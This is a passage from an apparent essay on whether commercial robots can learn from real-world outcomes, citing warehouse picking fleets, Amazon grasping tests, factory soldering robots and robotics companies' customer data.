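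Luck also affected outcomes less than it does in customer service. If a support agent responded to failures by imitating similar moments from successful conversations, many of those conversations might have succeeded because the courier was fast. The quantile method has the same weakness when there are few examples, since a lucky action can look like one of the better ones.

### Robots that work for customers

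Robots in commercial use already supply training data. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a fleet that has recorded more than 500 million attempts to handle objects in working warehouses. Training used 10 million of these attempts, chosen to be varied and to include failures. Readings of force, vacuum pressure and contact supply part of the training signal, which reduces the need for people to label each attempt. The paper predicts that improvements will compound as the fleet grows, but the size of the dataset alone is not evidence that they will.

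*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour et al., 2025) tested a learned method for choosing how to grasp packages. Over more than two million picks, the method reduced failures by 20% compared with one based on hand-written rules. The picks took place in Amazon test cells that resemble the company's warehouse operation, so the conditions were close to those of commercial work, but the result does not isolate the benefit of continual learning.

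A robot may need very little data to learn a narrow job. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that soldered parts on a live electric-motor production line. Their training used at most about 20 minutes of recordings per task, including human corrections, so a factory with a stable product may gain little from a large fleet's experience.

Companies report that robots are spreading, but not how much the robots learn from outcomes. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Apptronik collects data at customers' sites and uses it to train Google's Gemini Robotics models, and Skild AI has more than 60 paying customers. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) cites research in which driving models improved steadily as their training data covered more situations and behaviours. That research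 used recorded driving rather than feedback from passengers. Lyft's matching system did learn from paid rides, but it chooses which driver to send and does not control how the car is driven.

A robot's visible success can be a proxy for a later outcome. A robot may close a phone's box properly, but the customer may still find a scratched screen, and a customer who complains won't know which of the ten packing steps caused the scratch.
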